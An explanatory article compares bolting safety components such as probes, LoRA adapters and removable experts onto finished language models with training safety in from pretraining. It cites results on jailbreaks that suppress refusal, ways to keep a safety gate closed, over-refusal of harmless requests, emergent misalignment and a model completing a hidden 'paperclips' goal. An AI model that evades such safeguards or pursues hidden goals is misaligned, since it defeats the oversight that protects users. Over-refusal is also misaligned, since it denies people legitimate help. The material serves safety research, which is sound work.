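# Attached and jointly trained safety components in language models

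## Attaching a safety component and training it in

A large language model is a neural network that predicts which words are likely to come next in a passage. This lets it answer questions, write software and carry out tasks on a computer, but it can also produce dangerous output, such as working code for a cyberattack. Developers reduce this danger in two broad ways. They can attach a component to a finished model, such as a small classifier that flags harmful requests, without changing the model itself, or they can train the model to behave safely, which changes its internal numbers. The choice affects development time, since retraining a large model from scratch takes weeks or months. It may also affect how well the safety measures withstand attacks and further training.

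### How a model computes and learns

Software first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. For DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a recent Chinese model, that list has 129,280 entries, according to *Let the Gate Decide* (2026). Each token becomes a list of numbers, which passes through a stack of layers. The weights are the numbers that determine how each layer transforms its input. A large model has billions of them, and they stay the same from one user to the next. An activation is the list of numbers that a layer produces for a particular input, so it changes with the prompt.

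Later layers build abstract features out of simpler ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of an image model whose first layers detect edges and whose deeper layers combine such features into faces. A model learns these features through training. It makes a prediction, and a formula called the loss measures how wrong the prediction was. The training software then calculates how a slight increase in each weight would change the loss. Together, these values form the gradient. The software moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats the procedure on the next batch of text. Freezing a weight means leaving it unchanged during these updates. A frozen model still computes as before, and training something on top of it doesn't change its weights.

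### The stages of training

Pretraining comes first and takes most of the computing power. The model learns to predict enormous amounts of text, which produces a base model with broad knowledge but no settled role. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant through supervised fine-tuning (more training on example conversations) and reinforcement learning (rewards for good outputs). Developers then combine the model with other software, the stage at which the Safety Report places filters that block harmful inputs or outputs.

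Midtraining comes between the two main stages and uses selected data. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of 6.9 billion parameters (weights) on 500 billion tokens of web text, then midtrained them on 50 billion tokens of longer or better documents. Supervised fine-tuning took about 4 billion tokens, and a last step used 270,000 pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The conversations that made these models into assistants came to less than 1% of the text used in the earlier stages. Each base model took roughly 20,000 hours on an H100 chip, which is a lot to repeat for a change of safety method, even though these models are small by current standards.

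*Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that "midtraining" has no standard definition and uses the word for any phase between pretraining and posttraining. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) uses it for the cooldown at the end of pretraining. The midtraining phase in the *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) ran to 1.2 trillion tokens, more than twice what Tice and colleagues used for all of pretraining. So "late" describes where an intervention falls in the training sequence but indicates very little about how much data it involves.

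### The kinds of component

An adapter is a small set of added weights that alters what a frozen model computes. *CLEAR* (2026) uses a LoRA adapter, which adds the product of two thin matrices to a weight matrix. A gate computes a number from the prompt and scales the adapter's contribution by it. This number should be near zero for a harmless prompt, so the model runs almost as it would without the adapter. On a dangerous prompt, the adapter pushes the answer towards refusal or safe guidance. The adapter is trained only on harmful requests paired with safe responses, and the original weights stay fixed.

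A monitor evaluates the main model's computation without changing it. Some monitors are separate language models that read the conversation. A probe is a much smaller classifier that reads the main model's activations. Because the main model produces these anyway, the probe adds little compute. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, trained a probe of about 350,000 weights on a frozen model with 501 billion, less than one added weight per million. They tuned its threshold to flag at most 5% of harmless validation sessions. On the test set, it caught 93.1% of harmful passages, compared with 72.7% for a monitor that used a full language model to read the text. Google already uses probes to detect misuse in the public versions of its Gemini models (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*).

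A memory module is a store that the model reads from while it computes. Engram, the design in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (2026), takes the last few tokens, converts them by a fixed rule into addresses in a large table, and fetches the vectors at those addresses. A gate compares the fetched vectors with the current activation and suppresses them where they don't match. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a released model, has Engram layers in two of its blocks to add capacity. The design matters for safety because it keeps stored patterns separate from the rest of the computation.

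Mixing safety data into training leaves no separate component that anyone could remove. Tice and colleagues added synthetic documents, making up about 1% of the tokens, about AI systems that behave well in high-stakes situations. Minder and colleagues inserted short first-person reflections on values into about a tenth of the pretraining documents. Another variant, conditional training, uses a token to mark each segment of text as good or bad.

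### Two questions inside "bolted on"

Safety methods for language models differ in where the safety-relevant structure sits and when it is added. The structure can have its own weights, which a developer can swap or delete, or it can be spread through the backbone, the main network. Independently of where the structure sits, the safety signal may change the backbone's weights from the start of training, only late in training, or never. The usual complaint that safety work after pretraining is bolted on conflates location with timing. *From Model Training to Model Raising* (2025), for example, objects to "slapping on a corrective value system after the fact".

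*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called SGTM, which reserves a few units in every layer for a risky subject before training begins. Training on text labelled as belonging to that subject updates only the reserved weights. On text labelled as ordinary, the software switches those weights off, so the rest of the network learns to work without them. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero. The reserved weights are as structurally separate as an adapter's, but the method shapes the whole network from the first training step.

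*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar method, REX, to existing mixture-of-experts models. In these models, each layer holds many parallel sub-networks ("experts"), and a router sends each token to a few of them. REX adds new experts and steers text on hazardous biology or hacking towards them. The original experts continue training on general text, and the hazardous knowledge in them fades. The developer removes the new experts before public release.

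| Where the structure sits | Backbone never changes | Backbone changes late | Backbone changes from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate weights | Cyber-misuse probe on a frozen model (Alfano and colleagues) | REX, removable experts added to a finished model (Jin and colleagues) | SGTM, units reserved before training (Shilov and colleagues) |
| The backbone's own weights | (empty) | Documents about well-behaved AI, added in midtraining only (Tice and colleagues) | Reflections on values throughout pretraining (Minder and colleagues) |

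One cell is empty because an intervention can't store anything in weights it doesn't change. The backbone may still contain useful structure from ordinary training, and much of the argument for attaching components depends on that.

Similar components can belong in different columns. A model learns Engram's table in training, whereas *NGM* (2026) builds a comparable memory from a frozen model's existing token embeddings, without training. A separate component can also be merged into the model. In *LoRA*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) point out that a developer can add the adapter's matrix product to the original weights, which leaves no extra part at run time, and can subtract it later.

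### The two objectives

Write $\theta$ for the backbone's weights, $\theta_0$ for their values in the finished model, and $\phi$ for the weights of the component. Attaching solves

$$\min_{\phi}\; L_{\text{safe}}(\theta_0,\phi).$$

Only $\phi$ moves. Kramár and colleagues train their probes this way: they run labelled prompts through the model, store the activations from a middle layer, and adjust the probe until its scores match the labels. Joint training solves

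$$\min_{\theta,\phi}\; \big[\,L_{\text{LM}}(\theta,\phi)+\lambda\,L_{\text{safe}}(\theta,\phi)\,\big],$$

where $L_{\text{LM}}$ is the ordinary next-token loss and $\lambda$ sets how much safety counts against it. The objective in REX has this form, with two extra terms that govern how much of each kind of text the router sends to the new experts. It also restricts which data may update which experts, a rule that the formula leaves out. Where safety enters purely as data, there is no $\phi$ and no separate safety term. The safety text sits inside the next-token loss, and its share of the mix does the work of $\lambda$.

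Hu and colleagues describe the same contrast for fine-tuning in general. They optimise one objective over either all the weights or an added set, which for the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 can be as small as 0.01% of the total. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) applies the comparison to safety. It trains reasoning models on the same harmful questions and refusals twice, once updating every weight and once updating only a LoRA. An attached probe and a model pretrained on values are much harder to compare, because the data, the amount of compute and what each method trains all differ.

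Joint training has one mathematical advantage. Suppose $\phi^*$ is the best component that a developer can attach. The pair $(\theta_0,\phi^*)$ is also a permitted answer to the joint problem, since joint training may leave the backbone where it was. Hence

$$\min_{\theta,\phi}\,\big[L_{\text{LM}}+\lambda L_{\text{safe}}\big]\;\le\; L_{\text{LM}}(\theta_0,\phi^*)+\lambda L_{\text{safe}}(\theta_0,\phi^*).$$

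A larger search space cannot have a worse optimum, but the inequality applies only to the sum of the losses. The joint optimum may therefore predict better and have a somewhat worse safety loss, and gradient descent on a large network may not find that optimum. The more serious problem is that both sides of the inequality measure loss on the training examples. Many settings of the weights fit those examples about equally well but behave differently on new kinds of input, which attackers look for.

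*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) compared training only an output layer on a frozen backbone with training all the weights in image classifiers. Across ten pairs of familiar and shifted data, training all the weights raised average accuracy on familiar data from 83% to 85% but lowered it on shifted data from 66% to 59%.

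Their explanation, which they prove for a two-layer linear network, is that gradients change the backbone's features only along directions present in the training examples. The output layer adapts to the changed features, but unfamiliar inputs still produce features close to the old ones, which it then maps to the wrong outputs.

Training everything could still do better than training only the output layer when the pretrained features were weaker or the test data was very close to the training data. Training the output layer first and everything afterwards beat both methods on average, so training all the weights can help if it starts from a good output layer. Kumar and colleagues studied only late changes to a finished backbone. Their theory does not cover a model that trains jointly from its first step, which has no finished features to distort.

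### Representation and disposition

A safety loss can target a representation or a disposition. A representation is how the activations encode a property of the input, such as that a request is harmful. A disposition is what the model tends to do with that property. A probe's loss depends only on whether the probe can read the property from the activations, while refusal training scores the model's behaviour.

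A model's internal signals for harmfulness and refusal can disagree. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined chat models' activations at the last token of the user's request and at the last of the formatting tokens that follow it. At the earlier point, activations group by whether the request is harmful. At the later point, they group by whether the model will refuse, so a harmful request that it will accept lands among harmless ones. Under some jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around refusals, the refusal signal falls while the harmfulness signal stays high, and the model complies with a request it still encodes as harmful.

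The grouping alone could be a coincidence, so *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* also tested the effect of changing the activations. The researchers appended a question asking whether the request could cause harm, then shifted the activations for harmless requests along one of two directions. Shifting along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while shifting along the refusal direction generally left it at "No". In reply to a reader, the researchers accepted that their refusal direction may be shallow, producing the words of a refusal more than a decision to decline. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found harmfulness and refusal separable in five families of instruction-tuned models.

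When a model internally represents a request as harmful but still complies, a probe can flag the request without any change to the backbone. Making the model refuse requires an adapter or further training. A probe can't flag a request if the model has no representation of its harmfulness. All the models in these experiments had already been post-trained, so the results don't show how much of this representation comes from pretraining alone.

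### Four views

- The case for attachment is that a finished model already holds most of what safety needs, so a small added part can do the rest cheaply and without loss of ability, like the LoRA "safety patch" in *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025).
- Advocates of pretraining on preferences, Minder and colleagues among them, answer that values added at the end form a thin layer over habits the model already has, and that training should therefore include them from the first token.
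- Tice and colleagues hold that the last tenth of base-model training captures most of the benefit, which lets a developer start from an existing base model instead of paying for a new one.
- Shilov and colleagues would give risky knowledge its own weights while the model is still learning, so that a developer can later remove it with little damage to the rest.

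## The case for attaching safety to a finished model

Advocates of attachment argue that pretraining has already given the model a working concept of harm, and that a developer only has to connect this concept to refusal. They base this on cases like the jailbreaks that Zhao and colleagues studied, in which a model complies with a request it still encodes as harmful. The connection may be very small. Xue and Mirzasoleiman, in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, cite earlier work in which a single direction in the activations controlled whether a model refused.

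A developer can also train a small component in hours on one chip, replace it when the rules change and switch it off where it doesn't help. People who can't afford to pretrain a model can build a component for one that someone else has released. The case for attaching safety this way depends on whether the component makes a model about as safe as retraining the whole network would, with less damage to its other abilities. Several research teams have tested this by training an adapter and a full network on the same safety data.

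### How LoRA changes a frozen model

An ordinary layer multiplies its input $x$ by a weight matrix $W$. Full fine-tuning can change every entry of $W$, which amounts to adding a second matrix of the same size, $\Delta W$. LoRA builds $\Delta W$ from two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, so the layer's output becomes

$$h = Wx + \frac{\alpha}{r}BAx.$$

The matrix $A$ has $r$ rows, so $Ax$ is a list of $r$ numbers. Each number measures how strongly the input points along one direction. The matrix $B$ has $r$ columns, and the adapter adds these columns to the output in proportion to the $r$ numbers. The rank $r$ therefore limits how many patterns the adapter can respond to in that layer, and the constant $\alpha$ sets the adapter's strength. At rank 1, the adapter responds to one pattern in the activations and adds one fixed vector in proportion to it. This could be enough for a safety adapter if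 the pattern signals a harmful request and the vector promotes refusal.

A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16,777,216 weights. A rank-16 adapter for it needs 16 × 4,096 weights for $A$ and the same number for $B$. That is 131,072 in total, or 0.78% of the original. A rank-1 adapter needs 8,192, or 0.05%.

Training starts with random numbers in $A$ and zeros in $B$, so at first the adapter adds nothing and the model behaves exactly as before. Write $g$ for the gradient of the loss with respect to the output $h$. The gradients for the two matrices are then

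$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial B}=\frac{\alpha}{r}\,g\,(Ax)^\top,\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial A}=\frac{\alpha}{r}\,B^\top g\,x^\top.$$

Because $B$ is zero, the second gradient is zero too, and the first update changes only $B$. After that both matrices move.

### What refusal training does to other abilities

Reasoning models work through a problem in writing before they answer, and teaching them to refuse can badly damage that skill. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned all 32 billion weights of the reasoning model s1.1-32B on 1,000 harmful questions, each paired with a short fixed thought and a refusal. The share of harmful answers fell from 60.4% to 0.8%. But average accuracy on three mathematics and science benchmarks fell from 63.4% to 32.5%, below the 40.8% the underlying model had scored before it was trained to reason. Training on refusals with longer written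 reasoning left accuracy at 56.3%, but the model still gave harmful answers 30.8% of the time.

Xue and Mirzasoleiman used the same short refusals to compare full fine-tuning with LoRA on reasoning models of 7 and 14 billion weights. Their adapters had rank 1 and were only in the feed-forward parts of each layer, which process one token at a time. They measured safety with 310 harmful questions and used a separate model to judge the answers. The paper defines its safety score as the share of answers judged harmful, but its plots and discussion treat a high score as good, so the figures must be the share judged safe.

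At 7 billion weights, the best adapter checkpoints beat the original model on every reasoning benchmark, and their safety score was only about 0.03 below that of full fine-tuning. At 14 billion, the adapter matched full fine-tuning on safety and lost a little reasoning accuracy. These results slightly overstate the adapter's performance, because the researchers picked the best of ten checkpoints after seeing the scores.

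The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, is a more serious problem. Xue and Mirzasoleiman used the same rate for both methods. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret*, published in September 2025, found that the best rate for LoRA is about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning. A rate that suits the adapter could be far too high for the full network, which may explain some of the loss in reasoning ability. Huang and colleagues used the same rate as Xue and Mirzasoleiman for their full fine-tuning.

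Mou, Zhou and colleagues avoided this problem in *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* by giving LoRA a learning rate ten times higher. They trained ordinary instruction-following models on about 4,000 jailbreak prompts with safe responses. They also tried mixing in 12,000 general examples, the usual remedy for damage from full fine-tuning. The table gives their results for two models, in percent.

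| Model and training | Attack success rate (lower is safer) | MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test | MATH-500, competition mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, original | 40.05 | 70.43 | 71.2 |
| Full fine-tuning, safety data only | 0.05 | 67.22 | 60.4 |
| Full fine-tuning, safety and general data | 16.25 | 68.84 | 61.4 |
| LoRA, safety data only | 7.80 | 69.47 | 70.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 18.30 | 54.48 | 45.8 |
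| Full fine-tuning, safety data only | 0.05 | 9.34 | 32.6 |
| Full fine-tuning, safety and general data | 15.30 | 63.41 | 42.0 |
| LoRA, safety data only | 0.45 | 53.49 | 45.6 |

Full fine-tuning on safety data alone stopped the most attacks. LoRA came close on Llama but was further behind on Qwen, and both models kept nearly all of their other abilities. The pattern held for a Qwen model with 14 billion weights. LoRA did less well under direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers. On Qwen2.5-7B, LoRA with DPO reduced the attack success rate only to 29.4%, compared with 16.0% for full fine-tuning on the same safety pairs.

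Llama's 9.34% on MMLU is well below the roughly 25% that random guessing among four options would score. Forgetting facts can't lower a score that far below chance. Mou and colleagues read the outputs and found that models trained this way often refused harmless requests. Xue and Mirzasoleiman noticed something similar in their coding tests, where the fully fine-tuned model often refused to write a program unless the testing software began the answer for it. A good part of the reported loss of ability may therefore be over-refusal. Over-refusal still makes a model less useful, but it is a change in the model's willingness to answer, and a developer can avoid it by keeping the safety training away from harmless requests.

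Full fine-tuning doesn't have to be this damaging either. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes two kinds of remedy: safety examples that include reasoning, and changes to the training algorithm, such as freezing the weights that matter most for reasoning. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) teaches the model to reason about safety, selects training examples of moderate difficulty and then uses reinforcement learning with rewards that software can check. LoRA's advantage may be smaller over methods like these than over the crude refusal training in *Safety Tax*.

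### Why the other abilities survive

Mou and colleagues explain their result geometrically, using singular value decomposition, which breaks a matrix into a ranked list of input directions, each with a strength and a matching output direction. They measured how much the eight strongest input directions of the original weights overlapped with the eight strongest of the safety update. The largest overlaps were typically below 0.1 for LoRA and above 0.4 for full fine-tuning. They conclude that LoRA places safety in a subspace nearly orthogonal to the model's existing computation, so the two can't interfere.

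This evidence is weaker than it looks. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically overlap by about 0.016, and the largest overlap among the many thousands of pairs in such a comparison would be around 0.06 by chance. Almost any update unrelated to the eight strongest directions would therefore look nearly orthogonal to them. A full-rank square weight matrix also acts on every input direction, so no update can be orthogonal to all of it. The high overlap for full fine-tuning is more informative because chance wouldn't produce it.

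Xue and Mirzasoleiman tested whether reducing the overlap would help. Penalizing overlap during training made no significant difference. Removing overlap after training improved results on some benchmarks and slightly worsened them on another. Successful adapters have low overlap, but that probably isn't the main reason they work.

The paper's own explanation concerns how many directions an update can change. It analyzes a simplified model with a single linear map that already performs an old task perfectly and then learns a new one. The new task uses different input directions, but its examples contain a little noise along the old directions. The weights for the old task turn this noise into small errors. Full fine-tuning can reduce these errors by shrinking the old weights. Nothing in the new data counteracts this, so the old ability disappears if training continues to the optimum.

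An adapter of exactly the right rank spends its whole budget on the new task and has nothing left with which to erase the old one. If its rank exceeds what the new task needs by $\Delta$, the damage has an upper limit:

$$L_{\text{old}}\;\le\; C\,\frac{\Delta}{\operatorname{intdim}(\Theta_{\text{old}})}+\text{a vanishing term},\qquad \operatorname{intdim}(M)=\frac{\lVert M\rVert_F^2}{\lVert M\rVert_2^2}.$$

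Here $\Theta_{\text{old}}$ is the map for the old task and $C$ is the loss of a model that always outputs zero. The intrinsic dimension, $\operatorname{intdim}$, roughly counts the directions over which an ability is spread. If the rank is too high by four, the loss is at most about 3% of $C$ when the old ability has an intrinsic dimension of 118.5, and at most 26% when the dimension is 15.5.

So an adapter should work best when the new behavior is simple and the ability at risk is complex. Xue and Mirzasoleiman think refusal and reasoning fit that description. They also trained a 1.5-billion-weight model that followed instructions but did no extended reasoning, and LoRA did not give it a good trade-off between safety and usefulness. They suggest this is because following instructions is less complex than reasoning. But the model's size could explain the result just as well, since it was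 much smaller than the others, and the adapters of Mou and colleagues preserved instruction-following well in models of 7 and 8 billion weights.

### Applying safety only where it is needed

An adapter can weaken a model's abilities even when the backbone is frozen. *CLEAR* compared methods on about 262,000 prompts, half of them harmless. Llama-3-8B's accuracy in school-level mathematics fell from 75.1% to 66.7% with an ordinary LoRA and to 66.3% with full fine-tuning. *CLEAR* trained its adapter on about 65 times as many examples as Mou and colleagues did, with a learning rate 30 times as high. The number of examples and the learning rate together seem to matter as much as the adapter's small size.

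Keeping the adapter separate makes another remedy possible, which is to use it only on risky requests. Krishna, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangled Safety Adapters Enable Efficient Guardrails and Flexible Inference-Time Alignment*, developed this idea at Apple. Their adapters run beside the base model and read its activations without altering them. The base model produces a score for each possible next token, and the safety adapter produces its own. The system mixes the two:

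$$p=\operatorname{softmax}\big[\lambda z_{\text{base}}+(1-\lambda)z_{\text{safe}}\big].$$

The softmax function turns the mixed scores $z$ into probabilities. At $\lambda=1$ the output is the same as the base model's, and lower values give the safety adapter more influence. A developer can change $\lambda$ while the model is running, without retraining.

A second adapter can set $\lambda$ automatically by classifying the request. Krishna and colleagues first tested such classifiers as guardrails. They measured AUC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random harmful example above a random harmless one. On hate speech, with Qwen2.5-7B as the base model, the best adapter scored 0.98 and a separate classifier of similar size scored 0.92. On detecting false statements in summaries, the adapter scored 0.88 and the separate classifier scored 0.61. The adapter matched a separate classifier with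 7 billion weights on this task while adding less than 1% to the base model's computation.

The alignment test used Zephyr-7B, which had no explicit safety training. Each version was trained on human preferences for helpful and harmless answers. An ordinary LoRA cut the model's score on StrongREJECT, where lower is safer, from 0.58 to 0.04, but it also lowered the conversation score from 7.07 to 6.37 and MMLU from 51.2% to 46.0%. When a classifier switched on the safety adapter only for unsafe requests, the smallest design also reached 0.04 on StrongREJECT and kept a conversation score of 6.89. It raised the score on JailbreakBench, where higher is safer, from 15 to 74, compared with 66 for LoRA. A second design, which fine-tuned copies of the base model's last two layers, kept the full conversation score but was less safe, scoring 0.11 on StrongREJECT and 55 on JailbreakBench.

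MMLU still fell to 48.7% with the smallest design. The system uses the unmodified base model for any request it classifies as safe, so the whole loss must come from exam questions that the classifier flagged by mistake. StrongREJECT gives low scores to useless answers, so an early version of the adapter looked safe partly because it wrote poor text.

*CLEAR* applies a similar idea inside the model. Its gate reads activations from three layers while the model processes the prompt and produces a number $g$ between 0 and 1. Each adapted layer then computes $Wx+g\,\Delta W x$, with the same $g$ for the whole answer. The gate trains on prompts labelled harmful or harmless. One part of its loss penalizes any pair in which the harmful prompt doesn't score higher by a set margin, with extra weight on the pairs it confuses most. These are the results for Llama-3-8B, in percent:

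| Method | Harmful requests answered (lower is safer) | Harmless requests refused (lower is better) | School mathematics | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 32.25 | 2.80 | 75.06 | 66.76 |
| Full fine-tuning | 2.00 | 10.80 | 66.34 | 63.86 |
| LoRA, always on | 0.00 | 6.40 | 66.72 | 64.18 |
| *CLEAR* | 0.50 | 4.80 | 73.46 | 63.62 |

The gate prevented most of the loss in mathematics but none of the loss in general knowledge, where *CLEAR* ranked last. The backbone is frozen, so the adapter must have been partly active on harmless exam questions. On a smaller model, Gemma-2-2B, over-refusal doubled from 4.8% to 9.6%.

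Across four Qwen2.5 models, the gate's AUC rose with backbone size, from 0.78 at 0.5 billion weights to 0.96 at 7 billion. This supports the central premise of attachment, since a small gate can only detect a distinction that the backbone's activations already contain in some form. It also suggests the method would suit larger models than those tested.

A harmful prompt that gets a low gate score receives little or no protection. The main safety test used HarmBench requests in their plain form, but an attacker could search for wording that keeps the gate closed. The researchers also tested a different attack on Gemma, which altered the activations directly to produce a harmful answer. Depending on the layer, it succeeded 0% to 18% of the time against *CLEAR* and 31% to 54% against ordinary LoRA. However, they had added another defense that pushed suspicious activations back towards those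 of harmless prompts, so the lower success rate can't be attributed to the gate alone.

### Cost, revision and access

LoRA trains only a small fraction of the weights, but it doesn't reduce computing time in proportion. Fine-tuning has three parts of roughly equal size: running the model forwards, passing gradients back through the layers and calculating a gradient for each weight. LoRA avoids nearly all of the third part but still needs the other two. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide to the Thinking Machines experiments, puts the total at about 67% of full fine-tuning. The timings for *CLEAR* show a similar saving. On Llama-3-8B, LoRA took 3 hours 18 minutes on one chip and full fine-tuning took 5 hours 8 minutes. *CLEAR* took as long as full fine-tuning because it also had to train and run the gate.

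Memory use falls further, from 92 gigabytes to 34 in the same test. According to Thinking Machines Lab, LoRA needs only slightly more chips than running the model, whereas full fine-tuning usually needs about ten times as many. This lets university groups and small companies do safety work.

The compute gap between attachment and pretraining is far larger. *CLEAR* needed about five chip-hours, while each of the slightly smaller base models that Tice and colleagues pretrained took roughly 20,000. But other methods applied late in training share much of this advantage. Huang and colleagues completed their full fine-tuning in ten minutes on eight chips.

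A separate component helps most when developers need to revise a model's safety behavior. New jailbreaks appear after release, and changing the whole model means testing and deploying all of it again. Mou and colleagues simulated successive revisions by dividing 15 kinds of jailbreak into three groups and adding a safety patch for each in turn. Attack success on Llama-3.1-8B fell from 18.3% to 10.8%, then 5.8%, then 1.5%, while MMLU fell by less than one point. Patching in stages did somewhat worse than training one adapter on all the attacks at once, which reached 0.45%. The simulation also used a fixed set of attacks, whereas real attackers would respond to each patch.

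One server can hold many adapters and apply a different one to each customer's requests, as Thinking Machines Lab points out. A company could therefore run one base model under several safety policies. The safety an adapter adds may not last if customers fine-tune the model further, with or without LoRA.

Anyone who can download a model's weights can build a safety adapter for it, but they can also run the model without one. An attached adapter therefore protects a service whose operator controls the software. It offers little protection against misuse of openly released weights unless the developer merges it into the model before release, which makes it harder to revise later.

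### How much an adapter can learn

The main objection to LoRA is that such a small update can redirect what a model already knows but can't teach it anything new. The linear model of Xue and Mirzasoleiman gives this objection an exact form. If $\Theta_{\text{new}}$ is the map for the new task, then an adapter of rank $r$ leaves a loss of at least

$$L_{\text{new}}\;\ge\; C\left(1-\frac{r}{\operatorname{intdim}(\Theta_{\text{new}})}\right)$$

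whenever the right-hand side is positive. For a lesson spread evenly over 100 directions, a rank-16 adapter would leave at least 84% of the loss.

Real language models show a similar trade-off. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024) compared adapters with full fine-tuning on large collections of code and mathematics, and found that models trained with adapters learned less of the new material but generally kept more of their earlier abilities. After 20 billion tokens of code, the score on tests of those abilities was 0.617 with a rank-256 adapter and 0.545 with full fine-tuning. In mathematics, however, forgetting was almost equal with the two methods.

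*LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) found that LoRA forgot less than full fine-tuning even when both fitted the new task equally well, which suggests that adapters forget less not only because they learn less. At high learning rates, however, LoRA forgot more. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) found that plain LoRA lost substantial performance on earlier material. Penalizing changes to the weights that mattered most for that material recovered about four percentage points.

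Thinking Machines Lab tested how much adapters can store by varying their rank from 1 to 512 and searching for the best learning rate at each rank. On instruction and reasoning datasets of the size common in post-training, adapters of sufficient rank learned as efficiently as full fine-tuning. Low-rank adapters matched full fine-tuning until they ran out of capacity, then learned more slowly. Adapters in the attention layers alone did worse than adapters in the feed-forward layers, even with the same number of weights. *CLEAR* and its LoRA baseline both used attention layers only, so both may understate how well LoRA can perform.

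In reinforcement learning, even a rank-1 adapter matched full fine-tuning. Thinking Machines Lab attributes this to how little information the rewards carry. Its mathematics run used about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each, so if the reward for each attempt carries one bit, the model had only about 320,000 bits to absorb. A rank-1 adapter applied to all the matrices of an 8-billion-weight model has about 3 million weights, which is more than enough to hold that information.

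These results contradict the strict version of the objection. An adapter in one layer can respond only to patterns already in that layer's input, but adapters in successive layers can build on each other's output and together compute something that the original model did not. The limit depends on how much information the training data contains and how many weights the adapter has to store it.

A small attached component can easily learn refusal. The dataset from *Safety Tax* pairs 1,000 different questions with nearly the same response, so the model only has to learn one short text and when to use it. Xue and Mirzasoleiman found that rank 1 gave the best or nearly the best results, and that higher ranks mostly reduced reasoning accuracy. Mou and colleagues needed rank 16, which is still tiny for their 14-billion-weight model.

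It is harder to estimate how much capacity an adapter would need for broader values. Tice and colleagues added roughly 5 billion tokens of synthetic documents to training. A rank-256 adapter for an 8-billion-weight model has 0.7 billion weights. If each token carries one bit of information and each weight stores about one bit, the documents contain several times more information than the adapter could hold. But thousands of stories about well-behaved AI systems repeat many of the same lessons, so the new information in them may be a small fraction of that total. Capacity alone therefore doesn't rule out using an adapter for values.

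The training data may be the tighter constraint. An adapter trained only on refusals gets no examples of how to weigh honesty against loyalty, or of what to do when an instruction turns out to be harmful halfway through a task. Full fine-tuning on the same refusals would leave out the same examples. The four safety studies trained their adapters on refusals, safe answers or preferences between pairs of answers, and none compared an adapter with a model that had learned broader values during pretraining.

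## The case for putting preferences into pretraining

Advocates of pretraining on preferences argue that a base model learns to continue insults, scams and falsehoods as well as anything else in its training text, and post-training then has to counteract those habits. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, describe the usual procedure as "learning and then unlearning undesirable behavior". They cite evidence that large models are hard to make forget their training data, and that this gets harder as models grow. If so, refusal training only suppresses the old habits, and a jailbreak or further training can bring them back.

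In *From Model Training to Model Raising*, Aydin, Cyron and colleagues compare post-training to putting lipstick on a pig. They regard the usual order, abilities first and values second, as an accident of history. Early models were too weak for their values to matter much, and when models grew more capable, developers added corrections to their existing procedures.

Aydin and colleagues propose rewriting the pretraining text instead. Ordinary training text comes from many authors, and the model learns to imitate all of them. The rewritten text would have a single first-person narrator. *Moby Dick* would open with the narrator sitting down to read it, and a biography of a scientist who faked data would include the narrator's thoughts on where the lying led. Its lessons would progress from simple definitions of honesty to hard dilemmas in medicine and law. Since all of the model's knowledge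 would come through this narrator, they expect that an attacker would struggle to separate the knowledge from the values.

Aydin and colleagues, who ran no experiments, propose that an existing model do the rewriting. They accept that this model might be easy to jailbreak, but nobody would be attacking it while it rewrote the text. They also accept that developers would have to settle on values before training starts, and that customers who want a neutral base model would get one that is harder to adapt. A further difficulty is that the new model would learn its values from text rewritten by a model that got its own values in post-training, so post-training must already work well enough to produce that text.

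### Choosing a character

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) of Anthropic give a more detailed account of how pretraining could limit what post-training achieves. They argue that a model has to simulate people to predict what they write. During pretraining it learns many characters, including real people, fictional people and science-fiction robots. Post-training then selects one character, the assistant, and refines it. The assistant's traits therefore come largely from characters already in the training text.

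This would explain why a model trained to write insecure code may start expressing a wish to harm people. Marks and colleagues suggest that the training examples are evidence about the assistant's character, and someone who secretly inserts security flaws is more likely to be malicious. If the user prompts in those examples ask for insecure code, the examples no longer imply malice, and the broader misbehavior doesn't appear. After similar training on GPT-4o, other researchers found a feature in its activations that they could adjust to strengthen or weaken the misbehavior. In pretraining documents, the feature was active on quotes from morally questionable characters.

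The Anthropic researchers also started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with an unfinished sentence about hiding a secret goal. The model filled in the goal of making paperclips, a stock example from stories about AI taking over the world. Post-training is very unlikely to have rewarded that goal, so the model probably took it from such stories. Marks and colleagues therefore want to add stories about admirable AI systems to the training text.

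Their account supports changing what the model reads, but it gives little guidance on when in training to do so. Anthropic itself has used such stories in a separate midtraining phase. And if the model already learns many decent characters in pretraining, good post-training might only need to select one of them.

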